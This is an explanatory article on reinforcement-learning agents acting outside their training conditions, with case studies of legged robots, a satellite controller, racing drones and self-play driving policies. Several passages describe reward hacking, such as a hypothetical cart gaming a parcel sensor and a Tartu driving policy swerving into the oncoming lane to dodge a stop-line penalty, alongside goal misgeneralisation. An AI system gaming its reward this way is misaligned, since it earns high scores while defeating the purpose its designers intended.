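# Reinforcement-learning agents that behave well beyond their training: cases, causes and testing before deployment

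## What does it mean to go beyond a training specification?

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, entirely in simulation and only on rigid ground. Their paper, *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, reports that the robot then walked through mud and snow with the same controller, without further tuning.

The controller was trained with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as joint angles or a camera image, and outputs an action, such as a target position for each joint. The environment changes in response, and a function that the designers wrote computes the reward, a number that grades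 what just happened. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide its actions. In most current systems that rule is a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable weights to turn observations into actions.

Training aims at the total reward over a whole run, or episode. That total is the return, and designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

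G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) works through a task that gives a reward of 1 at the finish. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, finishing in 15 steps is worth 0.86 and finishing in 17 steps is worth 0.84. The agent therefore has an incentive to finish quickly, although no term in the reward depends on speed.

The training algorithm runs the policy for many episodes and adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Early in training the actions are close to random, and a real robot would keep falling over, so most of the practice happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the environment would respond. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected many real deployments to follow this route, which requires the policy to work reasonably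 well as soon as it is deployed. Performing in unseen conditions without further training is called zero-shot generalisation. A policy with fixed weights can still adjust to conditions such as the ground underfoot if its input includes its recent history.

A training specification consists of the scenarios the agent will practise in, the reward, and the limits it must respect, all of which the designers choose before training. To say that an agent went beyond the specification, one first has to state precisely what it included.

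### A family of environments

The usual mathematical model of a single environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

One such process describes one level of a game or one robot on one floor. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, extended the model to a whole family by adding a hidden parameter, the context, on which both the dynamics and the rewards depend. Their example was a website whose visitors react differently to the same page according to age, location or device. In symbols, each context c picks out one member of the family:

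M_c = (S, A, T_c, R_c, ρ_c)

The states S and actions A are the same in every context, but the transition rule T, the reward function R and the starting distribution ρ may all change with the context c. Each value of c is one scenario, and the distribution p(c) gives how often each scenario occurs. Training uses one set of contexts, C_train, and testing uses another, C_test.

Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels, is a simple example of this scheme. The context is the random seed that generates a level. The standard protocol trains an agent on 200 fixed levels and tests it on the full range. Nearly all the test levels are new, but they come from the same generator as the training levels. A robot that moves from a simulator to a hillside faces a harder problem, called distribution shift, because the source of the scenarios has changed too. Even within a single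 scenario, an agent will reach states it never visited in training. Murphy distinguishes generalising across states from generalising across environments.

Kirk and colleagues' model requires the context to stay constant for a whole episode, but in the real world it can change partway through. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives the examples of a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass to let a pedestrian pass, which changes the friction, and a battery that drains as the robot works. A tester can handle the change in friction fairly easily by including the whole route, both pavement and grass, in the scenario. The battery is harder to handle because its charge depends on what the agent does. The charge therefore belongs in the state, and a scenario that fixes it in advance describes only the start of the run.

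Under this model, generalisation may still be impossible. Biedenkapp gives a counterexample with two contexts and two actions, in which the action that earns the reward in one context earns nothing in the other. An agent that can neither see nor infer the context has no way to tell which action to take. Learned behaviour carries over to a new scenario because the scenarios share some structure and the agent's observations give it enough information to choose its actions.

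### The generalisation gap

The simplest measure of how much performance survives the move is the generalisation gap. Write J(π, C) for the average return of policy π over the scenarios in C. Then

gap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test)

Suppose policy A averages 90 points on its training scenarios and 70 on unseen ones, a gap of 20. Policy B averages 60 and 58, a gap of 2. B is more predictable, but A scores 12 points higher on the unseen scenarios, which are the kind it will face in use. A policy that acts at random might score 5 on both and have no gap at all. Kirk and colleagues point out this problem with random policies, and add that the gap means little if the test scenarios are easier than the training ones or use a different reward scale. They recommend judging a policy first on its test performance and using the gap as a supplement, for instance when a user cares more about avoiding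 disappointment than about the highest expected score. That seems right, because the gap alone doesn't show whether either score is good.

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained driving policies in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, dimensions, drive train and other features were, trained on the more ordinary 80%, and kept the most unusual 20% for testing. On the 25-kilometre Nürburgring track, their method completed a lap in 95.87% of the training cars and 89.00% of the unseen cars, a gap of 6.87 percentage points. On the much shorter Grand Valley track, the figures were 99.76% and 98.06%.

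They also trained a comparison policy that received each car's true specifications in both training and testing. On Grand Valley, it tied for first among the five methods on the training cars, completing laps in 100% of them, but came last on unseen cars, completing laps in only 90.94%.

### Inside the range, outside it, and new combinations

Unseen conditions differ greatly in difficulty. Kirk and colleagues sort them using an example with friction and gravity. In training, only one of the two varies at a time, between 0.5 and 1, while the other stays at 1.

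A test with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is interpolation: the value lies inside the trained range, even if training never sampled exactly that number. A test with friction 0.2 is extrapolation, because no training run had so little grip. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values. The agent has met each of them, but never both at once. (The survey also describes this middle region as the convex hull of the training set, the area inside a string pulled tight around the trained points. That is a stricter definition, and the point 0.5, 0.5 falls outside it. An evaluator who reports success on "new combinations" should state which definition applies.)

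Generalization gets harder as more factors leave their trained range, and the difficulty also depends on the kind of factor. Kirk and colleagues expect extrapolation along an ordered quantity, such as mass, to be easier than extrapolation to a new category, such as a type of object the agent has never encountered. In 2021 they doubted that standard reinforcement learning would manage either.

That doubt now looks too strong as a general rule. In a second experiment, Grooten and colleagues took one car and varied its engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal in training, then tested between 50% and 150%. The trained region is only a quarter of the tested area. Outside it, their method finished laps in 99.90% of settings. Even the simplest policy they tried, which saw only the current observation and had neither memory nor information about the car, finished in 98.75%. However, this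 is a very easy kind of extrapolation, because power and mass vary smoothly and a car at 130% power presumably handles much like one at 125%. Problems were concentrated where two changes compounded each other. The strongest rival method struggled with cars that were both very light and very powerful.

### Scenarios, reward and limits

So far only the scenarios have changed. An agent can also go beyond its reward or its limits, and it can do any one of the three without the others.

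A hypothetical cart carries parcels in a warehouse. Its training scenarios all have dry concrete floors and a drop-off shelf against the north wall. Its reward is 10 points for each parcel that a sensor at the shelf registers, minus 1 point for each collision. Its limits are a top speed of 2 metres per second and a ban on entering the pedestrian lane.

When the cart drives on a wet floor, it is outside its training scenarios, though the reward and limits are unchanged. If it starts to form orderly queues with other carts on the usual dry floor, it is in a training scenario but doing something the reward was not designed to encourage. If it takes a corner at 2.5 metres per second, it has broken a limit, and it may well be earning more reward than ever.

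The records therefore need a separate column for limits. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests policies in simulated diabetes treatment, warns that policies trained to satisfy safety constraints on average may violate them once deployed, because the guarantee holds only for the training distribution. A policy could violate the constraints even if its average return on new patients were good.

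### Five outcomes

At least five different things can happen when an agent acts outside its specification, though newspapers and research papers tend to call them all "generalisation" or "emergence". The cart can illustrate each of them.

1. The same behaviour holds in a new condition. The floor is wet, and the cart delivers its parcels just as it did on dry concrete.
2. A new manoeuvre serves the intended goal. A wheel jams, which never happened in training, and the cart finishes its round by driving backwards.
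3. A desired behaviour appears that nobody rewarded. Where two aisles cross, carts begin to give way to whichever is carrying the heavier load.
4. The agent is competent but pursues the wrong goal. In a new warehouse the shelf stands against the south wall. The cart steers neatly around unfamiliar racks and unloads at the north wall.
5. The agent exploits a loophole. The sensor counts each parcel that crosses the edge of the shelf, so the cart slides one parcel in and out all day.

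Driving backwards and giving way are both emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that no reward term, demonstration or rule directly specified. Driving backwards is a new way to make deliveries, which earn points. Giving way is itself what people want, and it earns no points directly, though it may raise the score indirectly if blocked aisles delay everyone. Unloading at the wrong wall is goal misgeneralisation, which researchers have studied in purpose-built experiments. Sliding the parcel in and out is reward hacking.

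The two failures affect the generalisation gap very differently. A cart that unloads at the north wall earns no points, so its return collapses and the gap is large. A cart that skidded into a rack and never arrived would produce much the same gap, so you have to watch where the cart goes to tell whether it has lost its skill or is using it to reach the wrong place. The cart with the sliding parcel earns a very high return. It may well have found the trick during training, in which case its gap could be zero, and comparing returns under that reward would not reveal that the parcels aren't being delivered.

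### Surprising, or absent from training?

An outsider with access to the training records can check whether a behaviour was absent from training by looking at the ranges the simulator sampled, the terms of the reward and any demonstrations the agent copied. Accounts of such behaviour often call it "surprising" instead, but that depends on what the designers expected and perhaps on how long they had thought about it. Two engineers can watch the same video and disagree about whether it is surprising without either being wrong.

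In practice, surprising behaviour does not always involve conditions absent from training. ANYmal lifts a trapped foot clear of an obstacle, a reflex that Lee and colleagues say was "not specified in any way" during training. Nobody programmed the reflex, but the steps in their simulator regularly trapped the robot's feet, and one reward term rewarded lifting a swinging foot above the surrounding ground. Walking on mud does go beyond the training conditions, because the simulator contained no ground that could deform. So does a racing policy's ability to cope with 130% engine power after training up to 125%, though that would surprise hardly anyone.

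Anyone who claims that a feature was absent from training also has to specify the feature and the range of values that training covered. Friction is continuous, so almost every run has an exact value that training never sampled, and that kind of novelty is meaningless. A feature can also be missing from the simulator even though the agent received similar inputs during training. ANYmal's controller has no camera and receives only readings from the robot's own body. The simulator had no mud, but it did include slippery hills, and a foot sliding on one of those may have produced readings similar to those from a foot sliding in mud.

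## Which robots have coped with conditions absent from their training?

Legged robots, a satellite and racing drones have all worked in conditions that their simulators left out. The strength of the evidence in each case depends on what the training covered, what was new in the test, the measured results, and what the test left uncertain. Published accounts usually give the results first and tend to put the training ranges in a supplement, though those ranges sometimes make a striking result look more ordinary.

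### ANYmal in mud, on stairs and under load

Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal's controller on four kinds of simulated terrain: hills, slippery hills, fields of square steps 5 to 30 cm high, and staircases with stairs 2 to 20 cm high. The coefficient of friction, a measure of grip, averaged 0.7 on most terrain and 0.3 on the slippery hills. The simulator also applied random forces to the robot's body and added noise to its sensor readings. A person or a navigation program chose the direction of travel, so the controller only had to control the legs.

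Outdoors, the robot crossed mud, snow, moss and loose rubble, pushed through undergrowth and waded through running water, none of which were in the simulator.

In a damp forest, Lee and colleagues compared the learned controller with an older one based on a mechanical model of the robot. The learned controller averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud, while the older one managed about 0.20 on both. In thick vegetation the learned controller slowed to 0.25 metres per second, and the older one has no recorded speed. The learned controller never failed, but the older one failed frequently on branches, vegetation and mud, and a person had to reset the robot each time. If anything, these speeds overstate the older controller's performance, because they count only the stretches in which it was walking.

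The learned controller also drove two ANYmal robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American competition in which robots search underground spaces and nobody may physically help them. It completed four 60-minute missions without a failure. One robot went down a steep staircase, with a slope of about 45 degrees and a rise of 18 cm per stair. Stairs of that height were within the trained range, so the competition is better evidence that the controller can run for long periods than that it can handle unfamiliar conditions.

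Indoors, the researchers attached a 10 kg load, 22.7% of the robot's weight. The simulator had never included a payload. The loaded robot still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm, and on flat ground it kept its usual speed of about 0.4 metres per second, with an average heading error below 10 degrees. The older controller could not climb any step with the load.

The load was never simulated, but the simulator had applied external forces to the robot's body during training. Lee and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the robot's surroundings from the controller's internal activity, and in that reconstruction the load appeared as a downward force. The controller seems to have handled the load as a familiar kind of push. Part of the condition was still new, because a real load also changes how hard the body is to rotate, which a push does not.

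The foot-trapping reflex needs the same care, because the step that triggered it was 16.8 cm high and the controller had practised on steps of 5 to 30 cm. On flat ground the robot's front feet rise about 13 cm, so the step caught them. After the collision, the robot lifted its left front foot by as much as 22.5 cm and got over. Lee and colleagues measured how strongly the commanded foot height depended on each earlier sensor reading, and found that readings from the moment of collision kept a strong influence while the robot stepped up. The high lift was therefore a response to the collision, not chance.

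The mud and snow tests are the best evidence that the controller went beyond its training, but they are also the least well documented. Lee and colleagues don't report how many runs they made in the forest or how deep or soft the mud was. The step tests are better documented, with ten trials at each height, though even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. The researchers acknowledge that the robot would walk off a cliff if commanded to, but none of the tests examined this, the main danger of walking without a camera.

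### Legged robots with a map of the ground

A robot that can perceive the ground ahead can attempt terrain with few footholds, such as stepping stones and beams. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two trained controllers that receive a grid of ground heights around the robot. One is for ANYmal-D, a later version of the ANYmal robot, and the other is for GR-1, a humanoid made by the company Fourier. An attention module in each network weights every point on the grid according to the robot's current posture and motion. The high weights clustered around the next foothold, although nobody had labelled any footholds.

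In the first of two training stages, both robots practised in simulation with a perfect map. They trained on stairs, pits, rough ground, pallets, gaps and randomly placed stepping stones, and the humanoid also trained on beams. After this stage, the researchers tested the controllers on other simulated terrains. The humanoid's controller could also cross pentagonal stones, a single row of stones, narrow pallets and several gaps in succession.

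The researchers then added those same terrains to the second stage of training, along with pushes and errors in the map, before either robot walked on real ground. The terrains were therefore "unseen" only until stage two. A single row of stones, for example, was new to the humanoid's controller after stage one. By the time a real GR-1 crossed such a row, its controller had practised on simulated ones, so the crossing is evidence of transfer from simulation to hardware on a familiar type of terrain.

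Some conditions were still new to the controllers after the second stage. In simulation, both had a 100% success rate on an obstacle course that other researchers had designed and that wasn't used in training. On hardware, ANYmal-D crossed debris that shifted under its feet, and GR-1 walked along a loose, shaky beam 19 cm wide. The published lists of training terrains include no surfaces that move underfoot.

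The recovery movements are perhaps the most interesting result. When ANYmal-D's feet slipped down into debris, it propped itself up on a knee. When GR-1 slipped, it took a quick step forward. In another run, the humanoid was crossing a row of uneven stones while its velocity commands directed it to the left. It put its right foot down without leaving room for the other, so it hopped, swapped feet in the air, and reached the next stone with its right foot.

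GR-1's reward included a "no fly" term, which deducted points whenever neither foot touched the ground. Its weight was 5, the same as that of the reward for matching the commanded speed. The penalty for ending a run early, for instance by tipping over, had a weight of 200. The reward as a whole therefore favoured a brief hop that prevented a fall, even though no term specifically rewarded hopping and one penalised it.

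He and colleagues present the hardware tests mostly as demonstrations, without counts of attempts and falls. In their headline comparisons, the new method had success rates 26.5% and 77.3% higher than two rival methods, but these results come from simulation on terrains that the controllers had trained on. The humanoid also had help that it would not have outdoors. A motion-capture system tracked its position with fixed cameras, and software read the terrain heights from a digital model of the course made in advance. The test therefore shows that GR-1 could place its feet on difficult ground when it had a nearly perfect map, whereas ANYmal-D built its own map with onboard equipment.

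Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, removed much of that help. Their ANYmal-D and a two-legged robot called TRON1 sensed the ground and did all the computing on board. Their mapping network gives each cell of the terrain map an uncertainty value, so ground hidden behind an obstacle is marked as uncertain in the controller's input. Both robots handled terrains absent from their training, in simulation and on hardware. A competing method, which turns raw depth images directly into joint commands, did less well in their comparison and often needed further training on new terrains.

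### LeLaR: turning a satellite in orbit

In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite launched in January 2025. The controller turns the satellite to a commanded attitude, the direction it faces. InnoCube turns with three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel, the satellite's body rotates the other way. Once a second, the controller receives the pointing error, rotation rate, wheel speeds and other readings, and outputs a torque command for each wheel.

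Reinforcement learning had already controlled a robot in space. On 27 May 2025, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues used it to steer Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot inside the International Space Station (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, 2025). LeLaR's developers make the narrower claim that, to their knowledge, no AI-based controller had previously oriented a spacecraft by itself.

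The first version, which Djebko and colleagues call the base agent, trained entirely in simulation. The simulator varied the orbit and changed the satellite's moments of inertia, which determine how hard it is to turn, by up to 15% per axis. The agent could spin the wheels up to their physical limit of about 16,400 revolutions per minute (rpm) and change a wheel's speed by up to 336 rpm every second.

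Shortly before the first test, the team tightened the safety limits. Software now clipped wheel acceleration at 50 rpm per second and wheel speed at 1,000 rpm, or 500 rpm on one axis. The base agent had never trained with clipping, and the new limits left it about 15% of the torque it had in training. This matters most when stopping a wheel, because slowing one from 1,000 rpm to rest takes 3 seconds at full torque and 20 seconds at the clipped torque. A controller tuned for full torque could easily brake too late.

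On 30 October 2025, the base agent turned the satellite through about 149 degrees. It took 114 seconds to settle, which Djebko and colleagues define as the moment when the error on every axis falls below 1 degree and stays there for at least 15 seconds. Over the next 276 seconds, the largest recorded error on any axis was 0.66 degrees. This is a clear example of a documented condition that was absent from training, but the detailed results cover only one turn.

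The team then trained the agent further in simulation with the new limits included, so this second version, the flight agent, had already trained with clipping. The wheels also had faults that the simulator did not model. After being switched on, each wheel could fail to respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds. Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes failed to respond, and the measured speed could jump by more than 150 rpm when the true speed had not changed. Djebko and colleagues could have added these faults to the simulator after seeing the flight data, but chose not to because they wanted to test the agent without training it on them.

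On 13 December the three wheels started one after another, and the satellite still settled in 58 seconds. In a turn on 8 December, one wheel twice failed to respond to commands for several seconds near zero speed. The satellite couldn't hold its target accurately during those periods, and settling took 132 seconds. No controller can use a wheel that doesn't respond, but the flight agent kept the satellite under control and finished the turn once the wheel responded again.

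Two longer tests allow a comparison with simulation and with InnoCube's standard controller, which uses a classical proportional-derivative rule to set the torque from the pointing error and the rotation rate. In one test, the satellite made seven turns in a row, the first from whatever attitude it had at the time and the next six all the same 120-degree turn. In the other test, it made six different turns.

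| Test | Flight agent in orbit | Flight agent in simulation | Classical controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven turns: settled within 1° | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Seven turns: settling time | 44–96 s | 14–38 s | 66–74 s when it settled |
| Six varied turns: settled within 1° | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Six varied turns: settling time | 52–124 s | 26–96 s | 78 and 134 s when it settled |

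The flight agent reached the required accuracy every time, but it was slower and much less consistent in orbit than in simulation. The six identical turns took 36 to 38 seconds each in simulation and 44 to 96 seconds in orbit, where the average was 69. The start-up delay can't explain this, since the wheels were already running after the first turn. Poor response at low wheel speeds is a more likely cause.

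The last column of the table does not show that the flight agent outperforms classical control in general. Engineers tuned the classical controller by hand, in simulation, with no particular emphasis on high performance. InnoCube's original mission needed its antennas to point within about 90 degrees of the ideal direction, and one experiment needed 17 degrees. The flight agent trained with a reward that gave a bonus for getting within about 1 degree, which is also the threshold in the table. With a tolerance of 1.8 degrees, the classical controller settled in all seven turns of the first test, and with 2 degrees it settled in all six of the second. It also moved the satellite more smoothly than the agent did. Djebko and colleagues call the comparison a reference, not a contest. A carefully tuned classical controller might match the flight agent, but nobody has flown one on InnoCube.

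The accuracy figures also depend on the satellite's own instruments. InnoCube has no star tracker, the camera that many spacecraft use to find their true orientation. It estimated its attitude by adding up the rotation rates from a gyroscope, starting from a value that the team had set. A constant gyroscope error of 0.01 degrees per second would grow to almost 3 degrees over the 276 seconds of the first test without showing up in the recorded pointing error. The results therefore show that the agent could drive the measured error below 1 degree despite faulty wheels, but not where the satellite was really pointing.

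Thirteen turns across the two tests are also too few to reveal a rare failure. Separate software would have limited the consequences of a failure by shutting the controller down, but no shutdown was needed.

### Racing drones against a human champion

An opponent in a race, unlike a satellite's wheels, reacts to the controller's strategy. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones in simulation against other artificial pilots, then raced them against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion.

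Each training race had four drones. Three-quarters of the time, the learning agent's opponents were saved earlier versions of itself, a form of self-play. Otherwise they came from a fixed pool of 20 other policies. Some of those had trained alone purely for speed and had no information about other drones, so they flew recklessly around them. The simulator varied the drones' mass by 5%, and their thrust, drag and inertia by 10%. It also included a rough model of downwash, the turbulent air a drone pushes down onto anything beneath it. Geles and colleagues call the whole arrangement league play.

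The policy had trained in simulation on the same course it flew in reality, which had seven gates over about 75 metres. Real drones, real air and a human opponent were new to it, and it received no further training before flying with them. Further simulations then doubled the number of drones to eight.

A race lasted three laps, or 21 gates. The completion figures below give the average share of a race that a pilot flew before crashing or finishing, not the share of races that the pilot finished.

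| Setting on the real track | Races | Learned policy: average completion | Human: average completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone against the human | 5 | 100% | 53.33% |
| Three drones against the human | 4 | 91.67% | 58.33% |
| Four drones, no human | 3 | 90.87% | – |

Flying alone, both the policy and the champion completed every trial. With a flying start, the policy's best lap took 5.10 seconds and the champion's took 5.19. When they raced each other, the drones finished ahead of the human in all but one of the nine races. In that race, two drones collided with each other and the human took second place. A drone and the human's aircraft touched in mid-air once during the nine races.

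One contact in nine races is too little to estimate a collision rate, and the races may not have tested interaction with humans very hard. Geles and colleagues point out that once a drone leads a two-way race, the risk of hitting its opponent practically disappears. Their own drones usually led, and Schaepper took growing risks to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. The policy's perfect record in the duels therefore comes largely from flying ahead of him, with no opponent in its way. He was also the only human pilot, and a different one might have flown more patiently or blocked more.

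The figure of 50% fewer collisions comes from simulation, where each policy raced copies of itself in groups of up to eight. Averaged over all group sizes, league-play agents crashed in 23.30% of cases and agents that had trained alone crashed in 77.99%, a reduction of 70% rather than 50%. The comparison favors the league-play agents because those that trained alone had no information about their opponents, and in races of four they collided at the first gate 85% of the time. The difference in crash rates therefore shows that it helps to know where the other drones are.

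Four agents that had trained together, all able to observe one another, avoided collisions almost perfectly when they raced as the original group, because each had settled on its own line around the track. When Geles and colleagues raced copies of just one of these agents against each other, average completion fell to about 60%. The agents had learned to avoid their particular partners rather than drones in general. League-play agents completed about 90% of the race in groups of four, but their performance fell as more drones were added, averaging 56% with eight. In heavier traffic than they had trained in, they did better than the alternatives but were still too unreliable to share airspace with.

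The autonomous drones had a large advantage over the human. Forty-two motion-capture cameras measured the position and velocity of every aircraft up to 400 times a second, and a desktop computer ran the policies. Schaepper flew by the video from his own drone, as racing pilots normally do. The results show that the learned tactics and flight control worked on real aircraft, but the study did not test how the policy would race with only a camera and a partial view of its rivals.

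Geles and colleagues rewarded the agent for its position in the race and penalised it for collisions and for coming too close to another drone. They also describe overtaking and collision avoidance as emergent, because nobody programmed these behaviours, but the reward encouraged both fairly directly, even if it left the manoeuvres to the agent.

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) gave their drone-racing agents 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first, with small deductions for crashes and violent turns. The reward had no term for overtaking, blocking or the distance to an opponent, but the agents learned to overtake and block. Their policies also transferred to real drones more reliably than policies trained alone with a reward for progress along the track,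 although both were trained in the same simulator with the same random variation. Pasumarti and colleagues claim only "some degree of generalization" to opponents absent from training.

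## Which driving behaviours appear without being rewarded?

Trained racing drones overtake because they earn points by getting ahead. Ordinary traffic also depends on habits with a less obvious payoff, such as letting another car merge or stopping for a pedestrian at the kerb. Several research groups have trained simulated drivers without showing them any human driving, and tested them only in simulation. Their results suggest which habits develop anyway.

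Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues built the best-known of these systems, Gigaflow, at Apple (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). It learns by self-play, with the same policy controlling every road user in the simulator.

### How self-play driving works

At the start of a training episode, the simulator places up to 150 agents at random on a road map and gives each a destination, sometimes with a few waypoints on the way. At every step, each agent receives the shape of the nearby road, the state of the traffic lights, and the position, size and speed of the road users around it, but no information about where they are going. One neural network computes an action for every agent, whether lorry, bicycle or pedestrian. The training algorithm updates that network using the experience of all the agents, so the traffic around each agent improves as the network does.

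A policy that only ever met careful copies of itself could come to depend on their care. Gigaflow's designers reduced this risk by giving the agents different rewards. Agent i's reward at each step is a weighted sum:

R_i = w_i1 r_1 + w_i2 r_2 + …

The reward terms r are the same for every agent, but the simulator draws most of the weights w afresh for each agent at the start of an episode. Reaching a waypoint always earns 1 point. Crossing a stop line at a red light loses an agent between 0 and 1 point, so an agent with a weight near 0 has little incentive to wait. The policy receives the agent's own weights as input, so one network can drive cautiously or recklessly depending on them. It never receives the other agents' weights, so it has to cope with both cautious and reckless drivers. Up to 5% of agents also occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

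Gigaflow's reward has nine terms. Agents earn points for reaching waypoints, for moving forward, and for staying centred in the lane and parallel to it. They lose points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line on red and, very slightly, for each step spent moving. The reward directly covers lane-keeping and stopping at red lights, so neither is emergent. No term covers how to merge, who goes first at a junction without lights, or what to do when the road is blocked.

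Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported rate of under $5 per million km, the run would have cost less than $8,000.

During training, the researchers saw agents take turns where two lanes became one, clear gridlocks, get through crowded roundabouts, and make multi-point turns to avoid an accident ahead. Their clearest evidence comes from a test in which an obstruction forced several lanes of a highway into one. After 1 billion training steps, only vehicles on the right got past, but after 100 billion, every vehicle did so reliably. Merging in turn is emergent in the sense used here, though agents have an incentive to do it, since a car stuck behind an obstruction earns nothing for progress and a car that forces its way in risks a collision penalty.

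In outside tests, the policy also waited at red lights that lasted much longer than any in training. The researchers had limited red lights in training to 10 seconds because they expected agents to run the light if waiting reduced their discounted reward too much. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute the result to the policy's "reactive nature". The network has no memory, so it cannot distinguish the fortieth second at a red light from the fourth.

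### Gigaflow on outside benchmarks

The researchers tested one policy, without further training, on three benchmarks that other groups had designed. CARLA is a driving simulator with hand-designed incidents along routes of 1 to 3 km. nuPlan and Waymax use scenarios of 8 to 14 seconds based on recordings of real traffic.

| Benchmark | Measure | Gigaflow | Best rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
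| CARLA Leaderboard test routes | Driving score out of 100 | 93 | 90 |
| nuPlan (Val14 scenarios) | Score out of 100 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Scenarios with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |

These are strong results for a policy that had seen none of the benchmarks' scenarios. However, it had trained on stretched, sheared and flipped versions of eight CARLA maps, so the CARLA score measures how it drove in new traffic on fairly familiar roads. The nuPlan and Waymax roads, which come from real cities, were new to it.

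Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also overstate the test when they describe the recorded scenarios as driving "amidst human drivers". The other cars start where real cars were, but a simple car-following formula then controls their speed, so no human responds to what the policy does.

The researchers reviewed all 187 of the policy's collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. In 78 of them, the policy's car was already overlapping something, usually a pedestrian, when the scenario began. They blamed another 104 on the benchmark's own cars, which sometimes swerved straight into the policy's car. They considered only the remaining five avoidable and the policy's fault. These were the researchers' own judgements, but the benchmark also registers collisions for the recorded human drivers in 0.61% of scenarios, so a collision is not always the driver's fault.

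Gigaflow's agents averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving, or 3 million km, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. For this test, the researchers made the simulator easier by removing the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, limiting traffic to 50 agents, leaving space between vehicles at the start, and replacing the randomised traffic lights with CARLA's regular ones. Every agent had cautious reward weights and chose 15 actions a second, compared with about 3 in training. Each drive lasted at most ten minutes, so the 17.5 years are the sum of more than 900,000 drives.

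The result is good evidence that cautious copies of one policy can share a road with almost no accidents, but much weaker evidence about how they would fare among other drivers. For reference, the researchers mention that American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. The researchers' own definition of an incident is stricter, but human drivers have to deal with bad weather, blocked views and reckless drivers, and the simulated drivers did not.

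### The Tartu tests of traffic rules

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) follows Gigaflow's approach. The researchers, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, trained two networks on a detailed map of the city and hope eventually to put a policy in a real car. The figures below are for the network they examined more closely, a Transformer, the type used in most language models.

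On the CARLA Leaderboard test routes, the Tartu policy scored 29, against Gigaflow's 93. CARLA multiplies the share of a route that a car completes by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. The Tartu policy completed 84% of the average route, but its average factor was 0.41, compared with 0.95 for Gigaflow. Much of the loss came from red-light and stop-sign infractions. Poor collision avoidance doesn't explain the difference, since the Tartu policy hit other vehicles less often than Gigaflow did, at a rate of 0.02 against 0.07.

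Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The training reward penalised a car for touching a red stop line, but CARLA's scoring also penalises a car that has passed the line and not fully entered the junction.

The remaining 16%, about 18 violations, were reward hacking. In the training simulator, a stop line covered only the lane entering the junction. The car avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and going round the end of the line.

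Training included no penalty for running stop signs. The Tartu map represents stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, and the researchers wanted cars to stop there only when they had to give way. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, there was nobody to give way to. In another 24%, the car gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, about 16 cases, it drove on and created a dangerous situation. These last cases were bad driving, but the other violations broke CARLA's rule without defeating the purpose of the training reward.

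The researchers then built their own scenarios on the Tartu map to look at particular rules.

In 128 scenarios, a car had to make a turn but started in the wrong lane. It turned from the wrong lane in only one of them. For left turns, it changed lanes only 1 to 3 seconds before turning, which might alarm a human driver behind it. The reward has no term for choosing the correct turning lane, but turning across another lane risks a collision.

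In 63 scenarios, two cars would collide at a junction or roundabout unless one changed speed. One car was on the main road, and the other was on a side road with a stop line ahead. There were no collisions, although 63 successes are still compatible with a true collision rate of almost 5%. The cars did not follow the rule about who should give way, as the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases and the car on the side road in 41%. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy and reran the scenarios, the outcome changed in only one of the 63. The policy apparently based who went first on the cars' positions and movements, not on the stop lines.

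This works when the cars run copies of the same policy. A human on the main road expects the other car to wait, and nobody tested what happens when that human meets a policy with its own rule for giving way.

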